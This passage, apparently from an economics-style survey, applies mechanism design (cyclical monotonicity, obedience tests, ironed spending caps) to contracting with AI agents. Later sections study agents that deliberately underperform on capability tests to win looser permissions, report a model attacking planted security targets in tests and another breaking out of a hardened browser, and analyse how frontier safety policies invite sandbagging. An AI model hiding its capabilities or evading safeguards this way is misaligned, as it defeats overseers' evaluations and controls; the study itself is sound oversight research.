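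Like the severe penalties discussed earlier, the repair does no harm only if honest agents never fail a test by mistake. The company must also be able to enforce the prohibition, and an agent with an unnoticed route to the supplier's systems could get around it. Prohibitions also don't control how the agent chooses among the remaining actions. An agent allowed to place both small and large orders may still place large ones for small projects, so the company needs rewards like the bonus above to make it use its information properly.

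### When honesty is one equilibrium among several

The revelation principle guarantees only that honesty and obedience form *an* equilibrium of the direct mechanism. Economists call this *partial implementation*. *Full implementation* also rules out equilibria with other outcomes.

With one agent, the difference arises only from ties. In the repaired contract, the strong agent gets 4 from honesty and at most 3 otherwise, so honesty is its only sensible choice. If the reward for m after a report of "weak" were 4, the strong agent would be indifferent between honesty and posing as weak, so posing as weak would also be an equilibrium. The company could break the tie by slightly raising the reward for s after a report of "strong".

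When there are several agents, each can have a strict reason to misbehave if the others do. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which two agents each have a private type of 0 or 1 and report one of those numbers. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Suppose the principal gets 10 if both tell the truth, 2 if both lie and −2 if only one lies. Honesty is an equilibrium, since an agent that lies alone loses 1. Lying is also an equilibrium, since an agent that tells the truth alone loses 1, but it gives the principal 2 instead of 10. The equilibria in which the agents randomise also give the principal 2 on average.

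Whitmeyer then adds a third message, with payoffs that make it better than lying whatever the other agent does. Neither agent will then lie, and when neither lies, telling the truth is better than sending the third message, so honesty is the only equilibrium. But the new mechanism isn't direct, because it has three messages for two types, and no direct mechanism in this example gives the principal 10 in every equilibrium. Whitmeyer proves that a principal can safely ignore indirect mechanisms in every environment only if it evaluates each mechanism by its best equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues make this assumption.

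Recommendations have the same weakness. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which a designer wants each of two agents to take a target action. One agent, chosen at random, does better by taking its target whatever the other does, while the other prefers to take its target only if the first does. If the designer only recommends actions, neither agent knows which role it has. Averaged over the two roles, each agent prefers to obey only if the other does, so they may both disobey. If the designer also tells the agents their roles, the first takes its target and the second follows, which makes obedience the only equilibrium. A designer who only recommends actions can therefore withhold information that would have made the agents obey.

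Rewards can also remove unwanted equilibria. Suppose two purchasing agents could share a bulk discount. Each gains 2 if both order, loses 1 if it orders alone, and gets 0 if it doesn't order. If the company recommends that both order, they may both obey or both hold back. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) uses a stricter test called *sequential obedience*, under which each agent must be willing to comply even if it expects only the agents before it in a sequence to do so. The company can pass this test by giving one agent a reward of slightly more than 1 for ordering. That agent will order whatever the other does, so the other will order without a reward. The two agents are identical but receive different contracts. *Contracting for Coordination* associates this kind of inequality with contracts designed to guarantee a good result in every equilibrium.

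Whitmeyer also shows that unrestricted payments can make honesty the only equilibrium while reducing the principal's payoff by an arbitrarily small amount. The payments depend on pairs of agents' reports. If everyone else is honest, an agent's added payments average zero whatever it reports, so honesty remains its best choice. If agents report some types more often than honest agents would, large enough payments give at least one agent a reason to change its report. This could suit AI agents if rewarding them doesn't reduce the principal's payoff. But the result requires that the agents' types be independent and that each agent's payoff depend only on its own type, the outcome and its payment, so it does not cover the two-agent reporting example, where each agent also cares whether the other has told the truth.

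## Testing whether a planned behaviour can be enforced

A company can use the incentive constraints to check a contract it has already written. Usually, though, it starts with the behaviour it wants from each agent and needs to know whether any rewards would produce it. It cannot try every reward schedule, because there are infinitely many. Economists have a test that needs only the planned behaviour and the agents' own payoffs.

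Bergemann and colleagues call the planned behaviour a *policy*. For each type and signal, it names one action that the type can carry out. A policy is *implementable* if some reward schedule makes honesty and obedience optimal. The test below applies when rewards depend on the report and the action but not on the state, as when the company sees each order but not what the project needed.

### Rochet's cycle test

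In the simplest case, the agent learns nothing new after it reports, so the policy gives each type a single action. The company prohibits every other action after that type's report and attaches a reward to the one that remains. Jean-Charles Rochet's *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) establishes when suitable rewards exist.

Suppose the company wants agent 1 to buy from supplier A, agent 2 from supplier B and agent 3 from supplier C. Any agent can claim to be any other. The agents value the suppliers as follows.

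| Agent | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

To stop agent 1 from posing as agent 2, the reward for using A must exceed the reward for using B by at least 2. For the same reason, B's reward must exceed C's by at least 2, and C's must exceed A's by at least 2. Together, these conditions require A's reward to exceed itself by at least 6, so no rewards work for all the agents. The company could find rewards that work for any two of them. With only agents 1 and 2, for example, it could make A's reward 2 or 3 higher than B's.

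A policy is implementable exactly when it satisfies Rochet's condition, *cyclical monotonicity*. This means that for any cycle of types, the gains each type would make, before rewards, by switching to the action assigned to the next type add up to zero or less.

If suitable rewards exist, Rochet's condition follows from adding up the honesty constraints around the cycle, because every reward appears once on each side and cancels. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, describes the converse, that suitable rewards exist whenever the condition holds, as much less obvious. He proved it by extending a theorem about convex functions to arbitrary preferences.

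Earlier theory mostly covered types that could be ranked from low to high, such as buyers ordered by how much they would pay for one more unit. For them, the condition reduces to the rule that higher types never get less. No such ranking fits the three agents above. Rochet also lists later results that simplify the test. For instance, checking pairs of types is enough when the possible preferences form a convex set and there are finitely many outcomes. A list of a few separate types is not a convex set, so a company with such a list cannot assume that checking pairs is enough.

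The test also assumes that a reward simply adds to the agent's own valuation. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) extends cyclical monotonicity to payoffs without this additive form. This could matter for AI agents if training rewards change behaviour in a less direct way.

### Cycles of signals within a report

An agent that reads the project files can also take the wrong action after an honest report. To isolate this problem, suppose the company knows the agent's type. Each project is equally likely to need 0 or 1 units of capacity, and the agent can order either amount. The agent learns from the files exactly what the project needs, and the company wants it to order that amount. In the quadratic setting, an agent with bias b has these payoffs before rewards.

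| Project needs | Payoff from ordering 0 | Payoff from ordering 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −b² | −(1 − b)² |
| 1 | −(1 + b)² | −b² |

Let r(0) and r(1) be the rewards for the two orders. The agent obeys on a project that needs 0 if r(0) − b² is at least r(1) − (1 − b)², which simplifies to r(0) − r(1) ≥ 2b − 1. On a project that needs 1, it obeys if r(0) − r(1) ≤ 2b + 1. The company therefore needs

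2b − 1 ≤ r(0) − r(1) ≤ 2b + 1.

An unbiased agent obeys without any rewards, since 0 lies between −1 and 1. An agent with a bias of 2 obeys if ordering 0 brings a reward between 3 and 5 higher than ordering 1 does.

If the company sets the difference at 2b, the middle of the range, the agent obeys even when the company has misjudged the agent's bias by up to 0.5. If the agent reads only a fraction q of projects correctly, the range narrows to 2b − (2q − 1) to 2b + (2q − 1). At 90% accuracy, the company can misjudge the bias by only 0.4.

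An agent that wants the opposite of what the project needs gets 0 when its order is wrong and −1 when its order is right. It will order 0 when the project needs 0 only if r(0) exceeds r(1) by at least 1, and it will order 1 when the project needs 1 only if r(1) exceeds r(0) by at least 1. No pair of rewards meets both conditions, however large the rewards are. A company that could later check what the project had needed could solve this with a reward of 1 or more for every correct order.

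Bergemann and colleagues state the general test as follows. Let U_t(a, s) be what type t expects from action a after signal s, before rewards. Take any cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, s_K that returns to s₁, and let a_k be the action planned after s_k. Then some rewards make type t obey exactly when every such cycle satisfies

(O)  Σ [U_t(a_k, s_k) − U_t(a_{k+1}, s_k)] ≥ 0.

Each bracket is the agent's loss, before rewards, from taking the action planned for the next signal in the cycle. For the agent that wants the opposite of the state, both brackets are −1, so the condition fails. For an agent with bias b, they are 1 − 2b and 1 + 2b, which add up to 2 for any b. So in this setting, large enough rewards can offset any constant bias and make the agent obey.

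### Finding the rewards with longest paths

The first half of the proof of (O), like Rochet's, adds the constraints around a cycle, in this case the obedience constraints, so that the rewards cancel and the condition remains. The second half constructs rewards from a graph. The example is the agent with a bias of 2.

1. **Draw the graph.** Draw a point for each signal and arrows between all the points. Label the arrow from s to s′ with the agent's gain, before rewards, from taking after s the action planned for s′. In the example, the arrow from "needs 0" to "needs 1" has the label −1 − (−4) = 3. The arrow back has the label −9 − (−4) = −5.
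2. **Find the longest paths.** For each signal s, let V(s) be the largest total of labels along any path that starts there. A path with no arrows counts as 0. Condition (O) ensures that no loop has a positive total, so a longest path never needs to visit a point twice. In the example, V is 3 for "needs 0" and 0 for "needs 1".
3. **Set the rewards.** Pay V(s) for the action planned after s and prohibit all actions that the plan never uses. The example agent gets 3 for ordering 0 and nothing for ordering 1, which is just enough to make it obey.
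4. **Check obedience.** The arrow from s to s′, followed by the longest path from s′, is itself a path from s. Its total therefore cannot exceed V(s). So V(s) is at least the gain from switching to the other action plus V(s′), which is exactly the obedience constraint.

If the plan names the same action after two signals, the arrows between them are labelled 0, so that action gets the same reward after either signal. For the agent that wants the opposite of the state, both arrows are labelled 1. Each trip around the loop adds 2 to the path's length, so there is no longest path and the construction fails.

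A computer can find the longest paths by extending them one arrow at a time until no total improves. Rochet describes this method for his condition and notes that it ends after finitely many steps. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) uses shortest paths to compute auction payments, which is the same idea with the signs reversed.

### Cycles of types across reports

Suppose next that the agent's bias is either 0 or 2, and only the agent knows which. Whichever bias the agent has, the company still wants it to order what each project needs. After a report of "0", the company sets r(0) = r(1) = 0. After a report of "2", it sets r(0) = 0 and r(1) = −4. An agent that has reported honestly will obey under the schedule it gets. The table gives the payoffs, including these rewards, when each agent places its best order after each report.

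| True bias | Report | Project needs 0 | Project needs 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "0" | Orders 0, gets 0 | Orders 1, gets 0 | 0 |
| 0 | "2" | Orders 0, gets 0 | Orders 0, gets −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | "0" | Orders 1, gets −1 | Orders 1, gets −4 | −2.5 |
| 2 | "2" | Orders 0, gets −4 | Orders 1, gets −8 | −6 |

The biased agent currently gains 3.5 by reporting "0". The company can add a *premium*, a fixed amount paid after a report of "2" whichever order the agent then places. The premium does not affect obedience, because it raises the rewards for both orders equally.

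If the biased agent can pass for the unbiased one, the premium must be at least 3.5 to keep it honest. If the unbiased agent can also pass for the biased one, no premium works, because any premium above 0.5 would lead the unbiased agent to claim to be biased.

Other schedules don't help. Let D₀ be the difference r(0) − r(1) after a report of "0", and D₂ the same difference after a report of "2". Obedience requires D₀ to be at most 1 and D₂ to be at least 3. We can set r(1) to 0 in both schedules without loss of generality, because the premium p can make up any fixed amount.

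- The biased agent gets D₂/2 − 4 + p from honesty and −2.5 from lying, so p must be at least 1.5 − D₂/2.
- The unbiased agent gets D₀/2 from honesty and D₂ − 0.5 + p from lying, so p must be at most D₀/2 − D₂ + 0.5.

The lower limit exceeds the upper one by 1 + (D₂ − D₀)/2, which is at least 2 because D₂ − D₀ is at least 2.

The same calculation works for any two biases. If they differ by 1 or less, a single schedule makes both agents obey, and the company need not ask which agent it has. If they differ by more than 1, no combination of schedules and premiums makes both obey. So when each agent can pass for the other, asking about bias never helps the company get correct orders from both. Its best alternative is to set the rewards for the more common bias, although an agent with the other bias will then get half of its orders wrong.

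The general condition uses the average payoffs in the table. Let G_t(t̂) be what type t gets on average if it reports t̂ and then acts in its own interest under the schedule for t̂, before any premium. Take any cycle of types t₁, t₂, …, t_K that returns to t₁, in which each type can pass for the next. Honesty requires

(T)  Σ [G_{t_k}(t_k) − G_{t_k}(t_{k+1})] ≥ 0.

In the example, the sum is (0 + 0.5) + (−6 + 2.5) = −3, so the condition fails. The company can ignore any cycle that includes a lie that would leave the agent unable to carry out any permitted action, because no agent gains from such a lie.

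Bergemann and colleagues prove that a policy is implementable exactly when (O) holds for every type and the company can choose schedules that both support obedience and satisfy (T). Whether (T) holds depends on the schedules chosen, because G_t(t̂) depends on the schedule for t̂. A company that tested (T) with only one schedule for each type could therefore reject a policy that other schedules would support.

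The proof of (T) uses longest paths again. If honest reporting is optimal, adding up the honesty constraints around a cycle cancels the premiums and leaves (T). The converse uses a graph with an arrow from t to every type t̂ that t can pass for, labelled G_t(t̂) − G_t̂(t̂). Let W_t be the largest total along any path that starts at t. The company adds a premium of W_t − G_t(t) after a report of t, so an honest agent of type t gets W_t in all. If the agent reports t̂ instead, it gets the label on the arrow to t̂ plus W_t̂, which cannot exceed W_t because it is the total of a path starting at t.

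### Four cases, and a model with two stages of information

Which conditions the company has to check depends on whether it knows the agent's type and whether the agent learns anything after reporting.

| | The company knows the type | Only the agent knows the type |
|---|---|---|
| No later signal | Rewards can support any feasible policy | Rochet's condition, applied to expected payoffs |
| Later signal | Condition (O) | Conditions (O) and (T) |

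In the top-left case, the company can prohibit every action except the one it wants. The top-right case is the same as Rochet's if all types can take the same actions and make the same reports. If some types cannot pass for others, the company applies the same test to fewer cycles.

The bottom-right case resembles *sequential screening*, in which a buyer learns about its preferences in two stages. For example, a traveller may buy an airline ticket with only a rough idea of how much the trip will be worth and find out exactly later. Krähmer and Strausz (2017) show in *Sequential versus Static Screening* that any such problem is equivalent to one in which the buyer learns everything at the start and the seller offers contracts with random quantities. This randomness replaces the buyer's uncertainty about its later valuation.

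Bergemann and colleagues use a similar reduction. They treat the whole reward schedule that follows a report as a good, and the premium as its price. G_t(t̂) is then the value that type t places on the good meant for t̂, and (T) is Rochet's condition applied to these goods.

In Krähmer and Strausz's model, the buyer's later choices depend on the valuation it has learned, not on its original type. A contract that makes an honest buyer truthful in the second stage therefore does the same for a buyer that lied in the first. This reasoning does not carry over to an AI agent whose bias still affects its choices after it has lied about that bias.

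In the two-bias example, the premium fails only because each agent disobeys after lying. The biased agent then orders 1 every time, and the unbiased agent orders 0 every time. If a lying agent always went on to obey, the unbiased agent would get −2 from reporting "2" and the biased agent would get −4 from reporting "0". A premium of exactly 2 would then keep both honest.

### Testing a policy by computer

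When the lists of types, signals and actions are finite, a computer can decide whether a given policy is implementable by solving a linear programme. It does not have to list every cycle or guess the right schedules. Bergemann and colleagues give the programme three kinds of unknowns:

- the reward for each action that the plan uses after each report;
- the average payoff of each type when it is honest;
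- the best payoff available to a lying agent after each false report and each signal.

The third kind makes double deviations manageable. With ten signals and ten actions, an agent that has lied can choose among 10¹⁰ ways of acting, since it can take any action after each signal. The programme avoids listing them all by using one unknown for each signal, which must be at least as large as the payoff from each action. This takes at most 100 inequalities for each false report. One more inequality caps the average of the ten unknowns at the agent's payoff from honesty. The obedience constraints are also linear, so the time needed to solve the programme grows only polynomially with the size of the lists. If a solution exists, it contains rewards that the company can use.

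Finding the *best* policy is much harder than testing one. With five types, ten signals and ten actions, there are up to 10⁵⁰ policies to compare. Myerson's linear programme searches over outcome probabilities with fixed payoffs. Here the rewards are unknown too, and multiplying them by the unknown probabilities makes the constraints nonlinear.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, find a similar contrast in a simpler setting, where the principal assigns an outcome to each report and cannot add rewards. A linear programme finds the best honest mechanism if outcomes can be random, but without randomness the problem is NP-hard even with only three outcomes, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem can again be solved quickly when all types rank the outcomes in the same way, for example when all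 loan applicants prefer a lower interest rate.

The test may be simpler for AI agents too if the company can put types, signals and actions in order. If higher types and signals always favour higher actions strongly enough in that order, both (O) and (T) reduce to the rule that actions must rise with type and signal. The company then has to compare only the policies that follow this rule.

The computer's answer can be wrong if the payoffs it receives are wrong. Suppose, in the two-bias example, that a company tests its schedules for biases of 0 and 2, but its agent has a bias of 2.6. That agent obeys only if r(0) exceeds r(1) by at least 4.2, so the difference of 4 would not be enough.

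### How one-way certificates break the cycle

The two-bias policy fails because each agent can report the other's bias. Suppose instead that all agents with a bias of 2 can resell spare capacity and no unbiased agent can. The company can then require an agent to demonstrate resale before it accepts a report of "2". The unbiased agent can no longer make that report, so the upper limit on the premium disappears and any premium of at least 3.5 works. If only the unbiased agents can resell, the company can require the demonstration for a report of "0". The lower limit then disappears, and the company needs no premium.

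This argument extends to any number of types. Suppose no two types can pass for each other. If there were a cycle in which t₁ can pass for t₂, t₂ for t₃, and so on back to t₁, then t₁ and t₂ could pass for each other, because the verification order is transitive. This contradicts the assumption, so there are no cycles to check, and (T) holds whatever schedules the company has chosen to secure obedience.

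The company can set the premiums from the bottom up, starting with the types that cannot pass for any other. It then gives each higher type a premium large enough to outweigh anything that type could gain by posing as a lower one. These premiums give lower types no incentive to pose as higher ones, because lower types cannot prove that they qualify.

Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, use the same reasoning for a producer that can exaggerate its costs but not understate them. The buyer can then obtain any production plan. If the producer could also understate its costs, the buyer could obtain only plans in which producers with higher costs make no more of the good than those with lower costs. Krähmer and Strausz credit the one-directional result for a finite list of types to Sher and Vohra (2015), *Price discrimination through communication*. That paper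 studies buyers who have evidence about how much they value a good, such as proof that they are students. Sher and Vohra draw a graph with an arrow for each possible imitation, and any allocation is possible when the graph has no cycles.

A human principal often has little use for this extra freedom because using it requires paying the agent. Krähmer and Strausz show that even when producers can lie in only one direction, those with lower costs must still receive a minimum extra profit. When the producer's costs do not directly affect how much the buyer values the good, and every producer has the same outside option, the buyer's best contract is the same as if producers could lie in both directions. If rewarding an AI agent costs a company nothing, the company does not face this trade-off and can use policies that would be too expensive with a human agent.

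The premiums may still have to be large. In a chain of ten types, suppose each would gain 3.5 by posing as the one below if neither report carried a premium. The top type's premium must then exceed the bottom type's by at least 31.5. A training system that limits the size of rewards might not be able to provide such a large difference. The theory also treats the agent's type as fixed, but if the premium for reporting a high bias is a training reward, it could conceivably reinforce the bias the company wants to correct.

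Certificates of ability do not rank every pair of agents. For example, the two expert purchasing agents described earlier can each pass for the other. Because passing is transitive, all the types in any cycle can pass for one another. The company can therefore divide its list into groups of types that it cannot tell apart by testing, and check (T) within each group separately. When capability alone determines the verification order, the types in a group differ only in their preferences and beliefs. With several agents, the company may be able to tell these types apart from what the agents report about one another.

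Even when certificates rank all the types, the company can offer the premiums only if its rewards are graded and unlimited. If it can only allow or forbid actions, it cannot give a capable agent an extra reward for reporting honestly.

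## Setting permissions when an agent may hide its abilities

A company that deploys an AI agent it didn't build may have no graded rewards to offer the agent, only permissions that depend on its test score. Bergemann and colleagues use the quadratic setting to study how a spending limit should vary with the score when the agent can score low on purpose.

### A spending cap that depends on a test

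In the model, an agent's capability, c, is the largest order it can place. It can also place any smaller order, so a more capable agent can do everything a less capable one can. The company doesn't know c, only how common each value is. The agent's bias, b(c), depends only on its capability, and the company knows the formula, so an agent that proves its capability also reveals its bias. The bias is never negative and never exceeds the smaller of one half and the agent's capability.

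1. The company announces a cap, k(ĉ), for each possible score ĉ.
2. The agent takes the test. It can obtain any score up to c but none above it.
3. The agent learns from the project files exactly how much the project needs, θ.
4. The agent spends the amount it wants, θ + b(c), unless its capability or the cap is lower. It then spends the lower of those two.

The company loses nothing by setting each cap no higher than the score that earns it, for the same reason that it can safely block actions the reported type supposedly cannot take.

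### The best cap for an agent the company knows

Suppose first that the company knows the agent's bias, b, and that the agent can place orders of any size up to 1. With a cap of k, the agent spends exactly k on every project that needs more than k − b. Raising the cap slightly helps on those projects that need more than k and does harm on those that need less. Because errors count by their squares, the two effects balance when k equals the average need of the projects on which the cap binds. These needs run evenly from k − b to 1, so their average is (k − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to k gives

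k = 1 − b.

For example, an agent with a bias of 0.25 should have a cap of 0.75. The cap then binds on projects that need more than 0.5, and those projects need 0.75 on average.

The same result follows from the company's average loss, which for any cap between b and 1 is

kb² + (1 − k)³/3 − 2b³/3.

As the cap k rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − k)². The loss therefore falls until k reaches 1 − b and rises afterwards, so the best cap is 1 − b, which is lower for more biased agents.

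If the agent cannot place an order as large as 1 − b, a cap at that level has no effect, and the company would not want a lower one. The best cap for a known agent is therefore

min{c, 1 − b(c)}.

A company that knew each agent's type would give every agent this *known-type cap*. Its average result would be the complete-information payoff, the most it could achieve with caps alone.

### Why caps must not fall as capability rises

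A schedule of caps produces honest scores exactly when the cap never falls as capability rises. An agent never loses from a looser cap, and gains whenever it wants to spend more than the tighter one allows, so it will choose the score that brings the highest cap it can get. A more capable agent will therefore underperform if a lower score brings a higher cap, and otherwise has no reason to hide its true capability.

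This is much simpler to check than the cycle conditions for graded rewards. The company lets the agent do as it likes below the cap, so the agent has no recommendation it could disobey.

Suppose two agents are equally common. One has a capability of 0.8 and a bias of 0.2, so its known-type cap is 0.8. The other has a capability of 1 and a bias of 0.3, so its known-type cap is 0.7. If the company announces these caps, the second agent will score 0.8 to get the looser cap. The company would like to give the stronger agent a tighter cap, but no honest schedule can do that, so its best option is to give both agents the same cap.

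To find the best common cap, the company averages the rate of change of its loss over the two agents and sets the result to zero:

(1 − k)² = average of b².

Here the average is (0.04 + 0.09)/2 = 0.065, so the common cap is about 0.745. This is slightly below 0.75, the midpoint of the two known-type caps, because averaging squares gives extra weight to the more biased agent.

### Ironing and Proposition 3

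With many types, the known-type caps may rise over some ranges of capability and fall over others. Economists fix this by *ironing*, which flattens the parts of a schedule that slope the wrong way. Wherever the caps fall, the company pools the types around the fall and gives them one cap, using the formula above. It widens the pool until the caps just below it are no higher than the pool's cap and the caps just above it are no lower. An agent too weak to reach the common cap stays at its own capability and is not counted in the average.

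Bergemann and colleagues do all the pooling in one step. They write z(c) for (1 − k(c))², so that caps never fall exactly when z never rises. They then look for the z that is closest to b(c)² in the least-squares sense, subject to two restrictions: z must never rise with capability, and it must be at least (1 − c)², which keeps the cap at or below c. If z* is the solution, the best cap is

k*(c) = 1 − √z*(c).

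Least squares gives the right answer even though the company's actual loss is not a squared distance between z and b². Apart from terms that the cap does not affect, the loss is z^(3/2)/3 − b²√z. Its slope is (z − b²)/(2√z), which, like the slope of (z − b²)², is negative when z is below b² and positive when z is above it. In a pool where all types have the same z and no restriction binds, both measures are lowest when z equals the average of b². The two problems therefore lead to the same pools and caps.

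Their Proposition 3 states that these caps are the best honest ones. They achieve the complete-information payoff exactly when min{c, 1 − b(c)} never falls as capability rises. Two consequences follow:

- If bias never rises with capability, the company can use the known-type caps, and agents will score honestly.
- If bias never falls with capability, the best schedule is no better than one cap for everybody, so the test is worthless to the company.

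### Three ways bias might vary with capability

The following cases assume that capability is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.

**Bias falls with capability.** Let b = 0.5 − 0.4c, so bias falls from 0.3 for the weakest agent to 0.1 for the strongest. The known-type cap equals the agent's capability up to 0.833. Above that it is 0.5 + 0.4c, which reaches 0.9 for the strongest agent. The cap never falls as capability rises, so agents gain nothing from underperforming. The weaker, more biased agents would like the looser caps but cannot score high enough to get them.

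**Bias rises with capability.** Let b = 0.4c − 0.1, so bias rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The known-type cap peaks at about 0.786 and then falls to 0.70. If the company announced these caps, every agent with a capability above 0.786 would aim for a score of 0.786. The best policy is instead a common cap, k, of about 0.749. At this level, (1 − k)² and the average squared bias of the agents able to exceed the cap are both about 0.063.

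The test cannot improve on this. Among agents that can exceed the common cap, the company would like to loosen the cap for those with capabilities below about 0.878, whose bias is less than 0.251, and tighten it for the rest. But honest scoring allows the caps to differ only if the more capable agents get the looser ones.

**Bias is highest in the middle.** Suppose an agent with capability c has bias b = 0.08 + 1.6x(1 − x), where x = 2c − 1. The bias is 0.08 at both ends of the capability range and peaks at 0.48 when c = 0.75. As capability increases, the known-type cap rises to 0.623, falls to 0.52 and then rises to 0.92. The best honest schedule gives all agents with capabilities between about 0.569 and 0.837 the same cap of 0.569. Agents below that range can use their full capability, and agents above it get their known-type caps because they can prove that they are above the most biased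 range.

Pooling lowers the cap for some agents that the company would otherwise trust. An agent with a capability of 0.6 would ideally have a cap of 0.6, but it gets 0.569 because more biased agents could pass for it.

The table gives the company's average loss in each case.

| How bias varies with capability | No cap | Best single cap | Best caps based on the test | Known-type caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
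| Falls | 0.0329 | 0.0328 | 0.0328 | 0.0328 |
| Rises | 0.0396 | 0.0371 | 0.0371 | 0.0370 |
| Highest in the middle | 0.0743 | 0.0666 | 0.0644 | 0.0640 |

In the first case, the test gives the company the same payoff as full knowledge, but a single cap of 0.874 would do almost as well. It would raise the average loss by only about 0.00001, because the most biased agents are also too weak to spend much. The test is most useful in the third case, where it provides about 85% of the improvement the company would get by moving from the best single cap to full knowledge.

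Underperformance also does little damage in the second case if the company uses the known-type caps by mistake. The strong agents then get a cap of 0.786 instead of 0.749, and the average loss is 0.0372. The damage is greater if the company assumes that weak-looking agents are harmless and restricts only those that score 0.8 or more. Every agent that can score 0.8, and whose restrictions would otherwise bind, will then score below 0.8, and the loss rises to 0.0396, the same as with no caps.

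### What the model leaves out

Each level of capability comes with only one bias in this model, which rules out pairs like the two expert purchasing agents described earlier.

The company must also know how bias varies with capability. Suppose it believes that bias falls, as in the first case, when bias really rises, as in the second. It will give the strongest agent a cap of 0.9 instead of 0.7, and the company's average loss will be 0.0384, more than the 0.0371 from a single cap. The company can't detect the mistake from the test scores, because the caps in this schedule rise with capability and the agents score honestly.

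There is little evidence on which case applies to current systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares its model Astra with the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard hacking tasks. Each test included planted opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the planted targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This result fits the idea that bias can fall as capability rises, but it covers only two models, tested by their own developer. OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect such limits, and Astra, being more capable, might have been better at recognising a trap.

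Considering only caps is a further simplification. Bergemann and colleagues note that a different set of permitted actions can sometimes do better than an upper limit, although caps came close to the best result in their simulations. The model also assumes every agent reads the files perfectly.

### Letting the company choose from the agent's proposals

The company can keep more control if the agent proposes actions and the company chooses among them. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies a principal that depends on an agent to reveal which options are available. The agent can hide options but cannot invent them, and the principal can assess any option the agent reveals. As in the cap model, a more capable agent has every option that a less capable one has, plus others.

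Suppose a basic purchasing agent can obtain only offer A from suppliers, while a skilled negotiator can obtain both A and B. Offer A is worth 3 to the agent and 4 to the company, and offer B is worth 1 to the agent and 6 to the company. Without a purchase, both get 0. If the company always accepts the offer it likes best, the negotiator will hide B so that the company accepts A.

The negotiator will reveal B only if showing both offers brings it at least as much as showing A alone. The company can arrange this in two ways:

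- It can accept A from everybody. The agent always gets 3 and the company always gets 4.
- It can accept B whenever it sees it, and accept A on its own only one time in three. Either kind of agent then gets 1 on average. The company gets 6 from a negotiator but only 4/3 from a basic agent.

If two thirds of the agents are negotiators, the second policy gives the company about 4.44 on average, more than the 4 it gets by accepting A from everybody. If only half are, the second policy gives about 3.67, so the company should accept A from everybody. The second policy requires commitment, because the company must often turn down the only good offer it has.

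Gan and Li prove that the same pattern holds more generally. The payoff that the principal promises the agent must never fall as the agent's set of options grows. The best policy divides the types into ranges. In some ranges, each agent gets its known-type payoff, which is what it would get if the principal knew its options. Within each of the others, the flat ranges, all agents get the same payoff, however many extra options they reveal. These flat ranges correspond to the pools in the ironed schedule of caps, and there are at most as many of them as there are ranges over which the known-type payoff falls.

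Even a principal that knows exactly what the agent can do must give it at least the payoff it would get by refusing to reveal its options. The principal's harshest threat against refusal is the outcome the agent likes least among those the principal can bring about alone. In the purchasing example, that outcome is no purchase, which gives the agent 0.

In Gan and Li's model, the principal's payoff always rises when agents tend to have larger sets of options. In the cap model, a more capable agent can leave the company worse off. When bias rises with capability, as in the second case, the company's average loss is 0.033 with a known agent of capability 0.786 and 0.054 with one of capability 1. The loss is larger because the stronger agent is also more biased and chooses the action itself. In Gan and Li's model, by contrast, an option has the same value whoever proposes it, and the principal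 can ignore any option it dislikes.

The company can use this approach only if it can judge the proposals. For example, it may be able to compare two suppliers' prices but not judge how much capacity a project needs.

### Frontier safety policies as permission schedules

The largest AI developers publish policies that link what a model can do to the conditions under which they will use or release it. Bergemann and colleagues treat these policies as mechanisms in which the evaluation result is the report and the deployment conditions are the permissions.

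Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, pairs capability thresholds with protective measures. Two thresholds cover help with chemical or biological weapons, one covers systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage, and one covers the automation of research. More capable models require more protection. For example, Anthropic plans to apply its existing weapons safeguards to more uses once a model can replace scarce weapons experts.

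The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a similar structure. Bergemann and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, under which the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. They also quote Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, which allows general release only after a governance body approves the safety case for each critical capability level the model has reached.

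In September 2026, OpenAI applied its framework to Astra and concluded that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit development, but OpenAI suspected contamination, so it also tested the model on 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Experts then watched Astra break out of a hardened browser. OpenAI responded by strengthening monitoring, training the model further to refuse harmful requests, and limiting access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

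All three policies tighten safeguards as measured capability rises. If safeguards work like caps, the cap falls as the score rises, so a model that would benefit from fewer restrictions has a reason to underperform. The problem is most direct where a developer argues that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm. Anthropic's policy accepts that an early safety case against sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", and deliberate underperformance would weaken that case. The policy also acknowledges that future systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

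The cap model shouldn't be applied too literally, partly because these policies also guard against misuse. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. Restrictions against misuse are aimed at users, who do not take the evaluation and so cannot lower the score. A model with no preference about those restrictions has no reason to lower it either. A malicious user is more dangerous with a more capable model, so it makes sense to tighten these restrictions as capability rises, even if that gives a misaligned model a reason to hide what it can do.

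Safeguards also differ from caps on what the agent may do. A developer can protect a model's files from theft, or screen users' requests, without reducing the work the model does for legitimate users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was both the first model at the Critical level and the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Its high score brought closer supervision but did not keep it off the market. A model whose only goal was to complete its users' tasks might well prefer that outcome to a low score and little use.

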